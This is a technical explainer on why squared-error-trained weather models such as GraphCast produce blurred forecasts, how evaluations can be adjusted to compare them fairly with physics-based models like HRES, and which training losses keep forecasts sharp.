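Weather equations multiply some quantities together. For example, wind speed times a temperature difference describes how wind carries warm or cold air. When two quantities vary together, the average of their product differs from the product of their averages. If possible futures with stronger wind also have a larger temperature difference, a calculation from the mean wind and mean temperature will underestimate the average heat transport.

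The gap can be zero even when *N* is nonlinear over the range of possible states, although Ding and colleagues state that it never is. For example, if *N* cubes a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the average of the cubes and the cube of the average are both zero. Such exact cancellation is a special case, so their general point still holds.

The first experiment tested the one-step theory on artificial data. It used 3, 10 or 100 possible states, equally spaced between −1 and 1, with random probabilities of moving from each state to the next. One network learned to predict the next number by minimising squared error, and another learned the probability of each possible next state by minimising cross-entropy.

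With three states, the first network forecast about 0.75 from a starting value of 0 and about 0.50 from a starting value of 1. Both are averages that can never occur, because the only states are −1, 0 and 1. When Ding and colleagues scored the means of the forecasts, the networks were almost equally accurate, with an RMSE of 0.5852 for the squared-error network and 0.5850 for the one that learned probabilities.

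Only the second network recovered the probabilities. Ding and colleagues converted each squared-error forecast into a prediction that the nearest possible state was certain, which matched the true probabilities poorly. The size of the mismatch mainly reflects this conversion, since a single number cannot represent three probabilities.

The example also illustrates a problem with rollouts that Ding and colleagues did not test. If the squared-error network received its own forecast of 0.75 as input, it would be forecasting from a state that never appeared in its training data. The next forecast would depend on how the network happened to handle inputs between 0 and 1.

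### A fluid forecast twenty steps ahead

In their second experiment, Ding and colleagues simulated a fluid with two layers sliding past each other, in which a small disturbance grows into rolling vortices (the Kelvin-Helmholtz instability). They ran 200 simulations from the same starting state and added small random changes after every step, so the flows gradually diverged. They saved the density, pressure and two velocity components on a 128 × 128 grid every 0.2 time units, up to time 5.

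They then trained two networks of almost equal size to advance the flow by one saved step. One minimised squared error and gave a single forecast, and the other was a diffusion model. They used 180 of the simulations for training, including 10 for checking progress, and the remaining 20 for testing.

The squared-error network had a lower one-step RMSE than the diffusion model (0.0904 compared with 0.1089). In rollouts, both stayed close to the true flow until about time 1.6 (eight steps). By time 3 (15 steps), the squared-error forecast was visibly too smooth, while individual diffusion forecasts still had small vortices and sharp edges. Spectra averaged over five test simulations showed the same difference at times 3 and 4 (15 and 20 steps).

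Ding and colleagues also averaged ten diffusion forecasts from the same starting state. The average looked similar to the squared-error forecast and had almost the same spectrum. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that the squared-error network predicted something like an average of possible futures, even late in the rollout.

The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the rollout gave the long-range mean. Ding and colleagues' proof covers only a single step, and two maps can have the same spectrum with their vortices in different places. All 200 simulations also began from the same state, so the networks handled much less variety than a weather model does.

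The paper's *Supporting Information* (2026) also compares forecasts on four test simulations, using vorticity (the local rotation of the fluid) and the total momentum along the layers, which should stay almost constant. The table gives the range for three diffusion forecasts in each case. Vorticity errors are averages over the rollout, and momentum errors are percentages at its end.

| Test simulation | Vorticity RMSE, squared error | Vorticity RMSE, diffusion | Momentum error, squared error | Momentum error, diffusion |
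|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.302 | 2.306–2.330 | 3.24% | 2.38–4.46% |
| 14 | 2.835 | 2.768–2.823 | 4.73% | 0.30–0.71% |
| 31 | 1.536 | 1.416–1.452 | 2.30% | 0.31–0.63% |
| 137 | 1.309 | 1.216–1.226 | 2.81% | 0.03–1.23% |

The diffusion model conserved momentum better in 11 of the 12 forecasts. Ding and colleagues write that it did so in all 12, but its error in one forecast for simulation 3 was 4.46%, against 3.24% for the squared-error network. Momentum is density multiplied by velocity, so a perfect forecast of average density and average velocity could still give the wrong total momentum. Ordinary training errors could also cause a drift, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

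The vorticity results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the squared-error rollout is the long-range mean. Vorticity is calculated linearly from differences in velocity, so the mean velocity gives the mean vorticity. A true conditional-mean forecast should therefore have a lower vorticity RMSE, on average, than any individual diffusion forecast. Yet in three of the four simulations, all three diffusion forecasts had a lower error than the squared-error rollout. Four simulations are a small sample, but the result suggests that the rollout had drifted from the long-range mean, either because repeating one-step mean forecasts doesn't produce the long-range mean in a nonlinear flow or because the network had not learned the one-step mean well enough.

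## The trade-off between low error and realistic variability

A forecast is accurate if it is close to what happens, and realistic if it looks like real weather. When the outcome is uncertain, the forecast with the lowest error is generally not realistic, and making it more realistic raises its error. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved a general version of this trade-off for image restoration, the task of recovering a photograph from a noisy or blurred copy. The proof uses nothing specific to photographs, so it also applies to weather maps.

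### Two meanings of a good forecast

Blau and Michaeli use "distortion" for the average dissimilarity between each output and its own original, as measured by mean squared error, for example. Realism, which they call perceptual quality, depends on the distance between the distribution of all outputs and the distribution of all real images, regardless of which output belongs to which original.

One way to understand this distance is to imagine a player who sees either a real photograph or a restored one and has to say which it is. If the two distributions are identical, even the best player is right only half the time. The further apart the distributions are, the more often the best player is right.

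For weather, realism is measured by comparing several years of forecast maps with several years of real ones. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), another paper on image restoration, notes that such a measure constrains only the distribution of all the outputs taken together. A forecaster who issued a random map from the archive every day would therefore score perfectly on realism but have no skill.

Suppose a developer sets an upper limit on distortion and looks for the most realistic method within it, meaning the one whose forecasts have the distribution closest to that of real outcomes. Raising the limit admits more methods, so the best attainable realism can only improve or stay the same. If the developer tossed a coin each time to choose between two methods, the distortion would be the average of theirs and, for most ways of measuring the distance between distributions, the distance would be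 no greater than the average of theirs. For those measures, the curve of smallest attainable distance against distortion is therefore convex, and a given reduction in distortion sacrifices the most realism when distortion is already close to its minimum.

Changing the distortion measure doesn't remove the conflict. Blau and Michaeli tested a rule that avoids averaging by always picking the most likely original. They used noisy pictures of handwritten digits, and some of the originals were blank. As the noise increased, the rule returned more blanks, because a blank became the most likely single answer. The outputs were sharp, but as a collection they looked less and less like the originals.

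Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold. On each of six distortion measures, no program had both the lowest error and the highest realism. The most realistic programs had an RMSE nearly √2 times that of the most accurate ones, or about twice the squared error.

### The price of realism under squared error

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, calculated the exact trade-off between squared error and realism. They measure realism with the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two equally long lists of maps, this distance is found by pairing each map in one list with its own map in the other so that the mean squared difference within pairs is as small as possible, then taking the square root of that mean.

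Write *D*\* for the lowest possible mean squared error, which belongs to the conditional mean, and *P*\* for the distance between the distribution of conditional means and that of real outcomes. The lowest error of any forecast within a distance *P* of the real distribution is

$$D(P)=D^*+(P^*-P)^2$$

for *P* up to *P*\*. The formula follows from the earlier proof that a forecast's expected squared error is *D*\* plus its mean squared distance from the conditional mean. The conditional mean starts at a distance *P*\* from realistic weather, so a forecast within *P* has to move away from it by at least *P*\* − *P*. Squaring that distance gives the second term. A weighted average of the conditional mean and the most accurate fully realistic forecast achieves this minimum.

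The added squared error grows with the square of the distance closed, so the first steps towards realism add little. Closing half the distance adds a quarter of the error that closing all of it would add, and closing a tenth adds only 1%.

A forecast drawn at random from the predictive distribution is fully realistic, but its expected squared error is exactly twice the minimum. Given the input, the draw and the real outcome have the same distribution, so each has the same mean squared distance, *D*\*, from the conditional mean. They are also independent, so these two mean squared distances add, giving an expected error of 2*D*\*.

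At the coastal station, a forecaster who drew at random would forecast 30 m/s with probability 0.2 and 10 m/s otherwise. The forecast and the wind would differ with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the squared error would be 400 when they did. The expected squared error is therefore 128, twice the 64 for the mean forecast. In the three-town storm example, naming a town also had twice the error of the mean forecast, because each town was equally likely and naming one was equivalent to a random draw.

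A fully realistic forecast need not have more than twice the minimum squared error. Freirich and colleagues show that a random draw is often not the most accurate realistic forecast. A random draw is the most accurate if every component of the outcome is either fully predictable or completely unpredictable, but most weather lies between those extremes.

### Four forecasts with the same information

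The earlier single-variable example extends to a random draw. The outcome has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and its correlation with the conditional mean is 0.6. If both are normally distributed, each day's outcome varies around the conditional mean with a standard deviation of 0.8. All the forecasts in the table use the same input.

| Forecast | Standard deviation | Correlation with outcome | Mean squared error |
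|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Mean, partly rescaled | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Mean, rescaled to full variance | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Random draw | 1 | 0.36 | 1.28 |

The distance *P*\* is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the formula gives 0.64 + 0.4² = 0.80 for full realism. A forecaster gets this result by multiplying every conditional mean by 1/0.6. The random draw has the same variance but a much higher error, because its additional variation is unrelated to the outcome.

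The rescaled mean is realistic only across many days pooled together. If the conditional mean on a particular day is 1.2, the rescaled forecast is 2, which overstates what the forecaster expects. A set of random draws for that day would centre on 1.2 and show how much the outcome could vary.

At a correlation of $\rho$, rescaling the forecast to full variance multiplies the minimum error by 2/(1 + $\rho$). This factor is 1.25 at $\rho$ = 0.6 and approaches 2 as $\rho$ approaches zero. Making fine detail realistic therefore tends to increase the error by a larger factor, since fine waves are usually the least predictable. If a wave is completely unpredictable, its conditional mean is zero and there is nothing to rescale, so a realistic forecast needs random detail.

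Averaging several random draws brings the error back down. Every draw for a given day consists of the same conditional mean plus an independent random part with a variance of 0.64. Averaging *M* draws leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the variance of the random part to 0.64/*M*. The expected error is therefore

$$0.64+\frac{0.64}{M}=0.64\left(1+\frac1M\right)$$

Averaging two draws gives a mean squared error of 0.96, averaging four gives 0.80, and averaging fifty gives 0.65, which is within 2% of the minimum. But averaging also reduces the variance of the forecast, from 1 for a single draw to 0.37 for fifty.

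The mean of an ensemble of physics-based forecasts blurs in the same way. In *WeatherBench 2*, the mean of ECMWF's ensemble loses power as lead time grows, first at short wavelengths and then at longer ones, while the spectrum of HRES stays almost constant. Both use essentially the same physical equations, so the blur comes from averaging.

### Lower error without more knowledge

A blurred model can therefore have a lower RMSE than a sharp one even if it contains no more information. In the table, the conditional mean and its rescaled version rank the days identically, but the RMSE of the conditional mean is 11% lower. At a correlation of 0.9, the difference would be only 2.5%. When the lead time is so long that the correlation is zero, a physics-based model with perfectly realistic variability would have an RMSE 41% higher than a forecast of the long-term average.

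Lam and colleagues report that GraphCast's RMSE for the height of the 500 hPa surface was about 7% to 14% lower than HRES's. Smoothing could produce a difference of this size where the correlation is fairly low, but not where it is close to 1. Researchers have therefore looked for comparisons that separate a model's predictive skill from the effect of its smoothing.

### Blurring both competitors

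To let HRES also benefit from blurring, Lam and colleagues fitted blurring filters to the forecasts of both GraphCast and HRES. They chose the filters that minimised each model's RMSE against its own reference data, then compared the filtered forecasts. If a filter can adjust each wavenumber separately, RMSE is lowest when the amplitude ratio equals the coherence. After such filtering, a model has a lower RMSE than the other only if its waves match the real ones better.

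GraphCast still had the lower RMSE in 88.0% of the 1,380 comparisons, down from 90.3% without the filters. Its lead in most comparisons therefore can't be due to HRES being too sharp alone. However, the count of wins doesn't show how much the margins shrank, because a 10% advantage that fell to 1% would still count as a win.

A fixed filter weakens features of a given size by the same amount every day, whereas a learned model that approximates the conditional mean smooths more on days when the future is less certain. Identifying those days takes real knowledge about the weather, but ECMWF's ensemble also provides this information. The ensemble mean would therefore be a more demanding baseline for GraphCast than a filtered HRES.

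### Matching the spectra

Selz and colleagues propose a related method, spectral rescaling. It splits both forecasts into waves and scales those of the sharper forecast so that their power at each wavenumber matches the smoother one's. The error is then recalculated. Their poster says the aim is to make ECMWF's control forecast (the ensemble member with the best-estimate starting state) as smooth as the learned model's. Rescaling doesn't move the crests and troughs of any wave, so it doesn't change the coherence.

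Suppose that at some wavenumber the learned model has a coherence of 0.7 with the real weather and 70% of the real amplitude, which minimizes its squared error. The physics-based model has a coherence of 0.5 and full amplitude. In multiples of the real power, their squared errors are 0.51 and 1.00. Reducing the physics-based waves to 70% of their amplitude, to match the learned model, lowers their error to 0.79 and narrows the gap from 0.49 to 0.28. The remaining gap mostly reflects the learned model's better predictions. Optimal blurring would reduce the physics-based amplitude to 50% and the gap to 0.24, so matching the spectra leaves the physics-based model with a slightly larger error than optimal blurring would.

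Selz and colleagues found that smoothing improves mean-square scores, particularly at longer lead times. They used the rescaling to estimate how much of the learned models' reported advantage comes from smoothing alone, but their abstract gives no figure for the rest of the advantage. One can also reverse the comparison by training the learned model to produce sharp forecasts, as Subich and colleagues did with GraphCast.

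Another method, which Bonavita and Geer published in 2026, splits the squared error itself into two parts. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes the calculation, which first expresses both the forecast and the real map as departures from the usual weather. It then divides the forecast into a part that lies along the real pattern and a part at right angles to it. Information error arises when the first part is too weak or too strong, and the second part is noise error.

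In the single-variable example, the full-variance forecast has an information error of 0.16 and a noise error of 0.64. For the conditional mean, these are 0.41 and 0.23. Blurring lowers the total error from 0.80 to 0.64 by removing noise, but it also weakens the part of the forecast that was right. *Leveraging scale dependent accuracy measures for a fair comparison* (Seegebrecht, Wahl and colleagues, 2026) applies this split separately at each spatial scale, partly to forecasts from *WP-MIP*. It describes its first results as promising but doesn't say which models perform better.

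### Turning single forecasts into probabilities

*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) uses the potential CRPS to measure how good a probability forecast one could make from a model's output.

The calculation of a model's potential CRPS starts with about 730 pairs of forecast and outcome, from a year of twice-daily forecasts at one grid point and lead time. A statistical procedure replaces each forecast value with a probability distribution, choosing the distributions that give the lowest average CRPS. The only constraint is that a higher forecast never leads to a lower value for any quantile. The resulting average is the potential CRPS, and lower is better.

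The procedure uses only the order of the forecasts, so it assigns the same distributions if a model halves every departure from the average. Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes that depended on a known weather state. They compared four forecasts that all increase with that state and so contain the same information.

| Forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error | 90% quantile loss | Potential CRPS |
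|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weather state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Conditional mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Conditional median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Each of the usual scores favours the forecast designed for it, while the potential CRPS is the same for all four.

Gneiting and colleagues then tested forecasts for 2020 on a 1.5° grid. They compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from the same ECMWF states, and checked all three against ECMWF's own later estimates of the weather. GraphCast had the best potential CRPS for all three surface variables (pressure, temperature and wind speed) at all five lead times, from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES for pressure and wind but not for temperature.

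The temperature ranking was less robust when the learned models started from ERA5 instead, because whether they beat HRES depended on the lead time and on whether the reference was ERA5 or ECMWF's operational estimate. ERA5 also uses observations from several hours after the starting time, so a model that starts from it can have information that a real-time forecast wouldn't.

The potential CRPS doesn't remove every benefit of blurring. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, the conditional mean and the rescaled mean both score about 0.45, while a random draw scores about 0.53 because its random part changes the ranking of the days. Unpredictable small-scale detail in HRES can similarly obscure the useful part of its forecast at a single grid point. Averaging over neighbouring points might recover some of that information, but the procedure treats each point separately.

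A comparison with ECMWF's ensemble fits this argument. The ensemble's actual CRPS was generally close to the potential CRPS of HRES, but it was lower at seven and ten days. Gneiting and colleagues attribute this advantage to the additional information available to an ensemble.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Squared-error training weakens extremes, so a model's advantage in average conditions might disappear in the most dangerous weather. To test this, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) adapted the potential CRPS in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. Their version converts forecasts to distributions in the same way but scores only the part beyond a chosen threshold, such as the highest temperature on record for that month. It includes days when nothing extreme happened, so it also penalizes models whose distributions put too much probability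 on extremes that don't occur.

The study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES for 2020, using ERA5 as the reference. Raising the threshold hardly changed the ranking. For events beyond the monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. The advantage varied more from place to place. For values above the historical 99th percentile, HRES was the best of the four models in 19.3% of cases across grid points, variables and lead times, compared with 28.2% for FuXi and 26.3% for GraphCast.

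*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found a smaller advantage for learned models. It covered land outside Antarctica in 2022 on a finer 0.25° grid. HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora all started from ECMWF's operational states, which also served as the reference. In ordinary conditions, HRES was slightly better than all three learned models at day 1 on both squared error and potential CRPS. Aurora led for temperature at longer lead times.

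For record-breaking events, the ranking depended on the score:

- **Squared error on record days only.** HRES generally did best. This score ignores false alarms, so it rewards exaggeration. At the coastal station, someone who forecast 30 m/s every day would have no error on storm days.
- **Threshold-weighted squared error.** HRES did worst at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. This score counts all days, and the conditional mean still has the lowest expected value. If the record is 20 m/s, forecasting 18 when the wind reaches 22 costs 4, but forecasting 22 when it reaches only 18 costs 12.
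- **Weighted potential CRPS.** HRES did well at short lead times, but no model was consistently best. Aurora and GraphCast were ahead for cold records at medium and long lead times.

The table shows how often three of the models forecast heat and wind records, over all lead times together.

| Record | Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were wrong | Forecast records per actual record |
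|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES forecast almost exactly the right number of wind records, but most were in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Aurora forecast few, and most of those were right. For warnings, the trade-off is between a realistic number of record forecasts and a low share of false ones. GraphCast's wind forecasts fit this pattern less well, because it missed more records than HRES and a slightly larger share of its record forecasts were wrong.

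Biegert and colleagues also split the threshold-weighted squared error into two parts. The first reflects how well a model's forecasts distinguish days with different outcomes, and the second reflects how far its values are from the average outcome that follows them. The models were similar on the first part, although Pangu-Weather was consistently the weakest. Most of the difference between HRES and the learned models came from the second part. Any forecast with realistic variability is badly calibrated in this second sense when the outcome is uncertain. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the average outcome after a full-variance forecast of 2 is only 1.2.

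The two studies differ in year, grid, area, reference data and choice of learned models, so the smaller advantage in the second has no single clear cause. Using ECMWF's operational states as the reference may favour HRES slightly, as Biegert and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier study, starting the learned models from ERA5 may have favoured them.

### When the mean is the right forecast

For some users, a blurred forecast deserves its better score, although all these adjustments assume otherwise. Suppose an electricity company pays a penalty proportional to the square of its error in forecasting demand, and demand changes in proportion to temperature. The conditional mean temperature then gives the lowest expected penalty. If its correlation with the actual temperature is 0.6, rescaling the forecast to realistic variability would raise the weather-related part of the penalty by 25%,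 and using a random draw from the conditional distribution would double it.

Gneiting and colleagues describe choosing a loss in advance as "the usual, and principally superior, procedure", and recommend the potential CRPS only when doing so would make the comparison between forecasts unfair. Blau and Michaeli give medical imaging as a field where low distortion may matter more than natural appearance. Someone who has chosen squared error for good reason can use RMSE as it stands, but should include the ensemble mean among the physics-based forecasts being compared.

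Many decisions don't have quadratic costs. Suppose closing a harbour for a day costs €10,000, and leaving it open in a storm costs €100,000. On an uncertain day at the coastal station, the mean forecast is 14 m/s. A harbour master who closes only when the forecast exceeds 25 m/s would stay open, at an expected cost of €20,000. Following a random draw would close the harbour on a fifth of such days, regardless of whether a storm actually came, so the average cost would be €18,000. Closing on every such day would cost €10,000.

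The mean forecast can still lead to the best decision if the harbour master's records show that a storm follows one in five forecasts of 14 m/s. The potential CRPS measures this kind of usefulness. But someone who sees only the mean can't tell a day with a risk of a storm from a day when the wind is certain to be 14 m/s and closing would waste €10,000.

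## Training losses that keep a single forecast sharp

Developers can sharpen a single forecast by training the model with a loss that does not fall when the model weakens an uncertain feature. Most losses of this kind separate a map into waves of different scales and score the strength of the waves separately from their position.

### An amplitude term and a coherence term

Subich and colleagues began with the squared error at one total wavenumber *n*, where the forecast has power $P_n(x)$, the real map has power $P_n(y)$, and the coherence between them is $C_n$. They rearranged it into two terms:

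$$\Big(\sqrt{P_n(x)}-\sqrt{P_n(y)}\Big)^2+2\sqrt{P_n(x)\,P_n(y)}\,(1-C_n)$$

Squared error can be split into an amplitude term, which is zero if the forecast waves are as strong as the real ones, and a coherence term, which is zero if the two sets of waves line up perfectly. The coherence term's weight includes the forecast's own power, so a model can reduce the penalty for misplaced waves by making them weaker.

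Subich and colleagues' adjusted mean squared error (AMSE) changes only this weight:

$$\mathrm{AMSE}=\sum_n\Big[\Big(\sqrt{P_n(x)}-\sqrt{P_n(y)}\Big)^2+2\max\big(P_n(x),P_n(y)\big)(1-C_n)\Big]$$

The weight is now the larger of the forecast's power and the real power. If the forecast is too weak, the weight is the real power, which the model can't change, so the model has no incentive to shrink its forecast. If the forecast is too strong, the weight grows with it. Always using the real power would also remove the incentive to shrink, but taking the larger keeps the loss symmetric between forecast and truth.

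The table shows both losses for a wave with a real amplitude of 1 and a coherence of 0.6.

| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

The adjusted loss moves the best amplitude from 0.6 to 1. The two losses are equal at full strength, so the adjusted loss favors a sharp forecast only by raising the loss for weak ones.

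The formula can also serve as a score. *ThousandWorlds*, the benchmark for exoplanet climates, ranks the competing methods by the square root of the formula to check whether their ranking by RMSE was due to smoothness. The two rankings were similar.

### The mean at full strength

If all the possible futures have the same power as each other at each wavenumber, the formula implies that the ideal forecast is the conditional mean, amplified at each wavenumber until its power is realistic. Whatever the forecast's strength, its expected coherence is highest when its waves form the same pattern as those in the conditional mean, and the adjusted loss is then lowest when that pattern has realistic power. Like the rescaled mean in the earlier single-variable example, this forecast has a lower expected squared error than a random draw.

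If a storm's position is equally uncertain in every direction, amplifying the mean gives a sharp storm in the expected place. But if the storm is equally likely to pass far to the north or far to the south, the conditional mean contains two half-strength storms. Amplification would raise the fine waves of each to about 71% of their real strength, and the map would show two storms when only one can occur.

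Completely unpredictable waves have no mean pattern to amplify, so any arrangement with the right power has the same expected loss, and which one the network produces is arbitrary. At best, the result is one plausible state of the atmosphere. Its large systems are where the model predicts them and its fine detail has a realistic strength, but the position of the finest detail carries little information. Subich and colleagues call correct spectral amplitudes a necessary condition for plausibility, and the two-storm map shows they are not sufficient.

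The loss also sums power over the whole globe, so a feature that is too strong in one place can compensate for one that is missing elsewhere. Suppose two equally strong storms supply all the power at some wavenumber, and the model can place the first exactly but has no information about the position of the second. The model minimizes the expected loss by making the first storm's waves 41% too strong and leaving out the second storm.

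### Retraining GraphCast

During its original training, the 1° version of GraphCast adjusted its smoothing quickly, so Subich and colleagues expected a finished model to need only a little more training. They trained a published 0.25° version further on HRES starting states from 2016 to 2021. The first 25,000 updates used single six-hour steps, and another 7,500 used rollouts that lengthened to 12 steps, or three days. This took 26.2 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), while training a model of similar size from scratch takes about a GPU-year.

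Subich and colleagues tested the result on forecasts for 2022. A network could match the real spectrum by adding similar noise to every forecast, whatever the weather. To check for this, they grouped nine forecasts for the same time, each started 12 hours after the one before, and scored each group as an ensemble with the CRPS. Each group's lead time is that of its middle forecast.

For 500 hPa geopotential (the height of that pressure surface multiplied by gravity) five days ahead, the CRPS fell from 84.3 to 80.5 m²/s². When Subich and colleagues repeated the same training schedule with plain squared error, the CRPS fell to 82.1, so the extra training accounts for more than half of the improvement. The change of loss accounts for the rest, a 2% reduction from 82.1 to 80.5. The table gives the five-day scores for four variables and includes the version retrained on absolute error.

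| Version | Geopotential, 500 hPa (m²/s²) | Temperature, 850 hPa (K) | Humidity, 700 hPa (g/kg) | Eastward wind, 850 hPa (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GraphCast | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| Retrained, squared error | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Retrained, absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| Retrained, adjusted loss | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

Across these variables at 2.5, 5 and 7.5 days, the adjusted loss beat retraining on squared error in ten of twelve comparisons, all except wind at 2.5 and 5 days. But the absolute-error version, whose maps were still too smooth, beat the adjusted loss in eight of the twelve. The CRPS scores each grid point separately, so it doesn't directly measure whether a map looks realistic.

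The clearest benefit of the adjusted loss was that tropical cyclones in the forecasts for summer 2022 stayed about as strong as in the HRES starting states, instead of weakening as lead time grew. The retrained model's errors in cyclone position were equivalent to the original's, as expected if the new loss mainly amplifies patterns that the model already predicts. The distribution of surface wind speeds also came to match that of the HRES states.

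Forecasts of Storm Eunice show this amplification more directly. Subich and colleagues filtered the 3.5-day forecasts to emphasise features of 800 km and smaller. The original and retrained models produced very similar structures at these scales, but the retrained model's were stronger.

Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) used the loss in a similar way in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*. They trained a different kind of network on squared error, then switched to the adjusted loss for the short final phase, in which the size of each update shrinks to zero. They report sharper forecasts. When they used this phase for rollout training instead, accuracy improved at longer lead times. A developer can therefore train one network and finish it either way, without repeating the longer training that comes before the final phase.

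### From 1,250 km to 160 km

Subich and colleagues report in their abstract that retraining improved GraphCast's effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures are based on different criteria. The 1,250 km figure is the wavelength at which the original model's five-day forecasts had lost 25% of the real power. The 160 km figure is the wavelength, near wavenumber 250, at which the retrained model's long forecasts began to have too much power.

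Neither criterion suits both models. The retrained model's power dips slightly at moderate scales and recovers at finer ones, so a small change in the threshold for lost power could greatly change its effective resolution. The original model loses power at fine scales, so a test for excess power would miss its main fault. The spectra show that the retrained model keeps roughly realistic power over a range of scales where the original is much too weak, but the change from 1,250 to 160 km is not an eightfold improvement on a single measure.

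Neither figure measures whether the waves are in the right place. Subich and colleagues say that the phrase "effective resolution" should always prompt the question "effective at what?" A 200 km feature in a ten-day forecast may have the right strength, but that doesn't make its position predictable.

The excess power at small scales is noise that grows during the forecast. A version that Subich and colleagues retrained only on single steps produced more of this noise, with the excess starting at about 450 km. Its forecasts were also less accurate, with a CRPS of 94.7 for five-day geopotential. Small excesses can build up over a rollout. If each step made a wave 1% too strong, it would be 22% too strong after 20 steps. Training on rollouts includes these accumulated errors in the loss.

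Even then, the noise has little effect on the loss, because fine waves have little power. If power falls with the cube of the wavenumber, a wave at wavenumber 250 has less than a ten-thousandth of the power of one at wavenumber 10, so an excess of a few percent at wavenumber 250 adds almost nothing to the total.

Subich and colleagues suggest a different cause for the slight smoothing at moderate scales. In a rollout, each forecast also has to be a good starting point for the next step, and a smoother map may be a better one. The adjusted loss may also contribute when the strength of the real waves is uncertain. If their amplitude will be 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability and the coherence is 0.6, the best forecast amplitude is 0.9, because the coherence penalty increases with forecast amplitude only once the forecast is stronger than the real waves.

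### Filtering out the unpredictable scales

Developers can also exclude unpredictable waves from the squared error. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues did this for NeuralGCM in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023). NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that solves the equations for large-scale air motion and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation.

The loss for its deterministic version combines three kinds of error:

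- **Filtered squared error.** Kochkov and colleagues measured how quickly HRES's errors grow at each wavenumber. For each lead time, they filtered out the waves whose relative error exceeded a threshold, then compared what was left of the forecast with what was left of the real map. Weakening the filtered waves brings no benefit, because their errors no longer count.
- **Spectral error.** This compares the strength of forecast and real waves at each wavenumber, up to a cutoff, and ignores their position.
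- **Bias.** This averages the errors over many forecasts before squaring them, so it penalises persistent errors.

The spectral error had a weight of 0.1, compared with 20 for the main filtered squared error, and contributed little to the total loss. Kochkov and colleagues still found that the spectral and bias terms made forecasts sharper. They suggest that the physical equations help by passing energy from large scales to small ones.

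The highest-resolution version of NeuralGCM, with a 0.7° grid, had more realistic spectra than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and its spectra stayed roughly constant as lead time grew. It was still blurrier than HRES. Subich and colleagues point out that either the model's equations or its special training losses could explain its sharpness.

When Kochkov and colleagues trained a coarser, 2.8° version on squared error alone, its RMSE improved by several percent but its spectrum deteriorated during the forecast. That version still solved the same equations, so the equations were not enough to keep its forecasts sharp.

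### Mesh patterns and slow winds

A loss that corrects the spectrum can still leave other unrealistic features. *FastNet*, from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, tested three changes to the loss of a learned model with 1° resolution.

The model was trained further with the adjusted loss, which gave finer waves more weight, because large scales would otherwise dominate, and rebalanced the variables. The RMSE rose by a few percent at most, while the forecasts kept much more of their power between wavenumbers 10 and 100. Forecasts of Hurricane Ian had stronger peak winds and a clearer storm structure. For the strongest winds of 2022, the retrained model's three-day forecasts tended to be higher than the original model's, although both models' forecasts were usually too weak and the retrained model's were sometimes too strong.

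The adjusted loss didn't remove a spike of excess power near wavenumber 100. This wavenumber matches the 2° spacing of the mesh on which the network does its internal calculations, so the network's design is the likely cause. The spike also made the overall spectral error a misleading measure of realism. For temperature and humidity, this error fell at longer lead times, partly because the growing spike offset the power that blurring had removed.

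The second change added horizontal gradients, which measure how quickly each variable changes from place to place, to the loss. Without them, winds calculated from the model's pressure field around Storm Ciarán had a honeycomb pattern that matched the mesh. When they were included from the start of training, the pattern disappeared and the spike shrank, but RMSE got worse and the forecast storm was too far west at long lead times.

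The third change replaced the two wind components in the loss with wind speed and direction, and gave speed five times as much weight. This addresses the problem that speeds calculated from averaged components are too low. The forecast speeds became more realistic, but the highest were still too low, as expected when the ideal forecast is the mean speed.

A version with all three changes kept their main benefits and had an RMSE very similar to that of the model trained on squared error alone. The developers describe the work as a proof of principle because they didn't search for the best settings.

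### Showers and wavelets

Rain forecasts are harder to sharpen by correcting their spectrum. In Subich and colleagues' ensemble test, the adjusted loss worsened the CRPS for six-hour rainfall at short lead times and improved it only slightly at long ones. They explain that rain is often concentrated in small areas and never negative, so its waves don't behave like independent random values. A narrow shower consists of many waves whose crests coincide at one point. Shifting those waves at random leaves the spectrum unchanged but turns the shower into a field of ripples.

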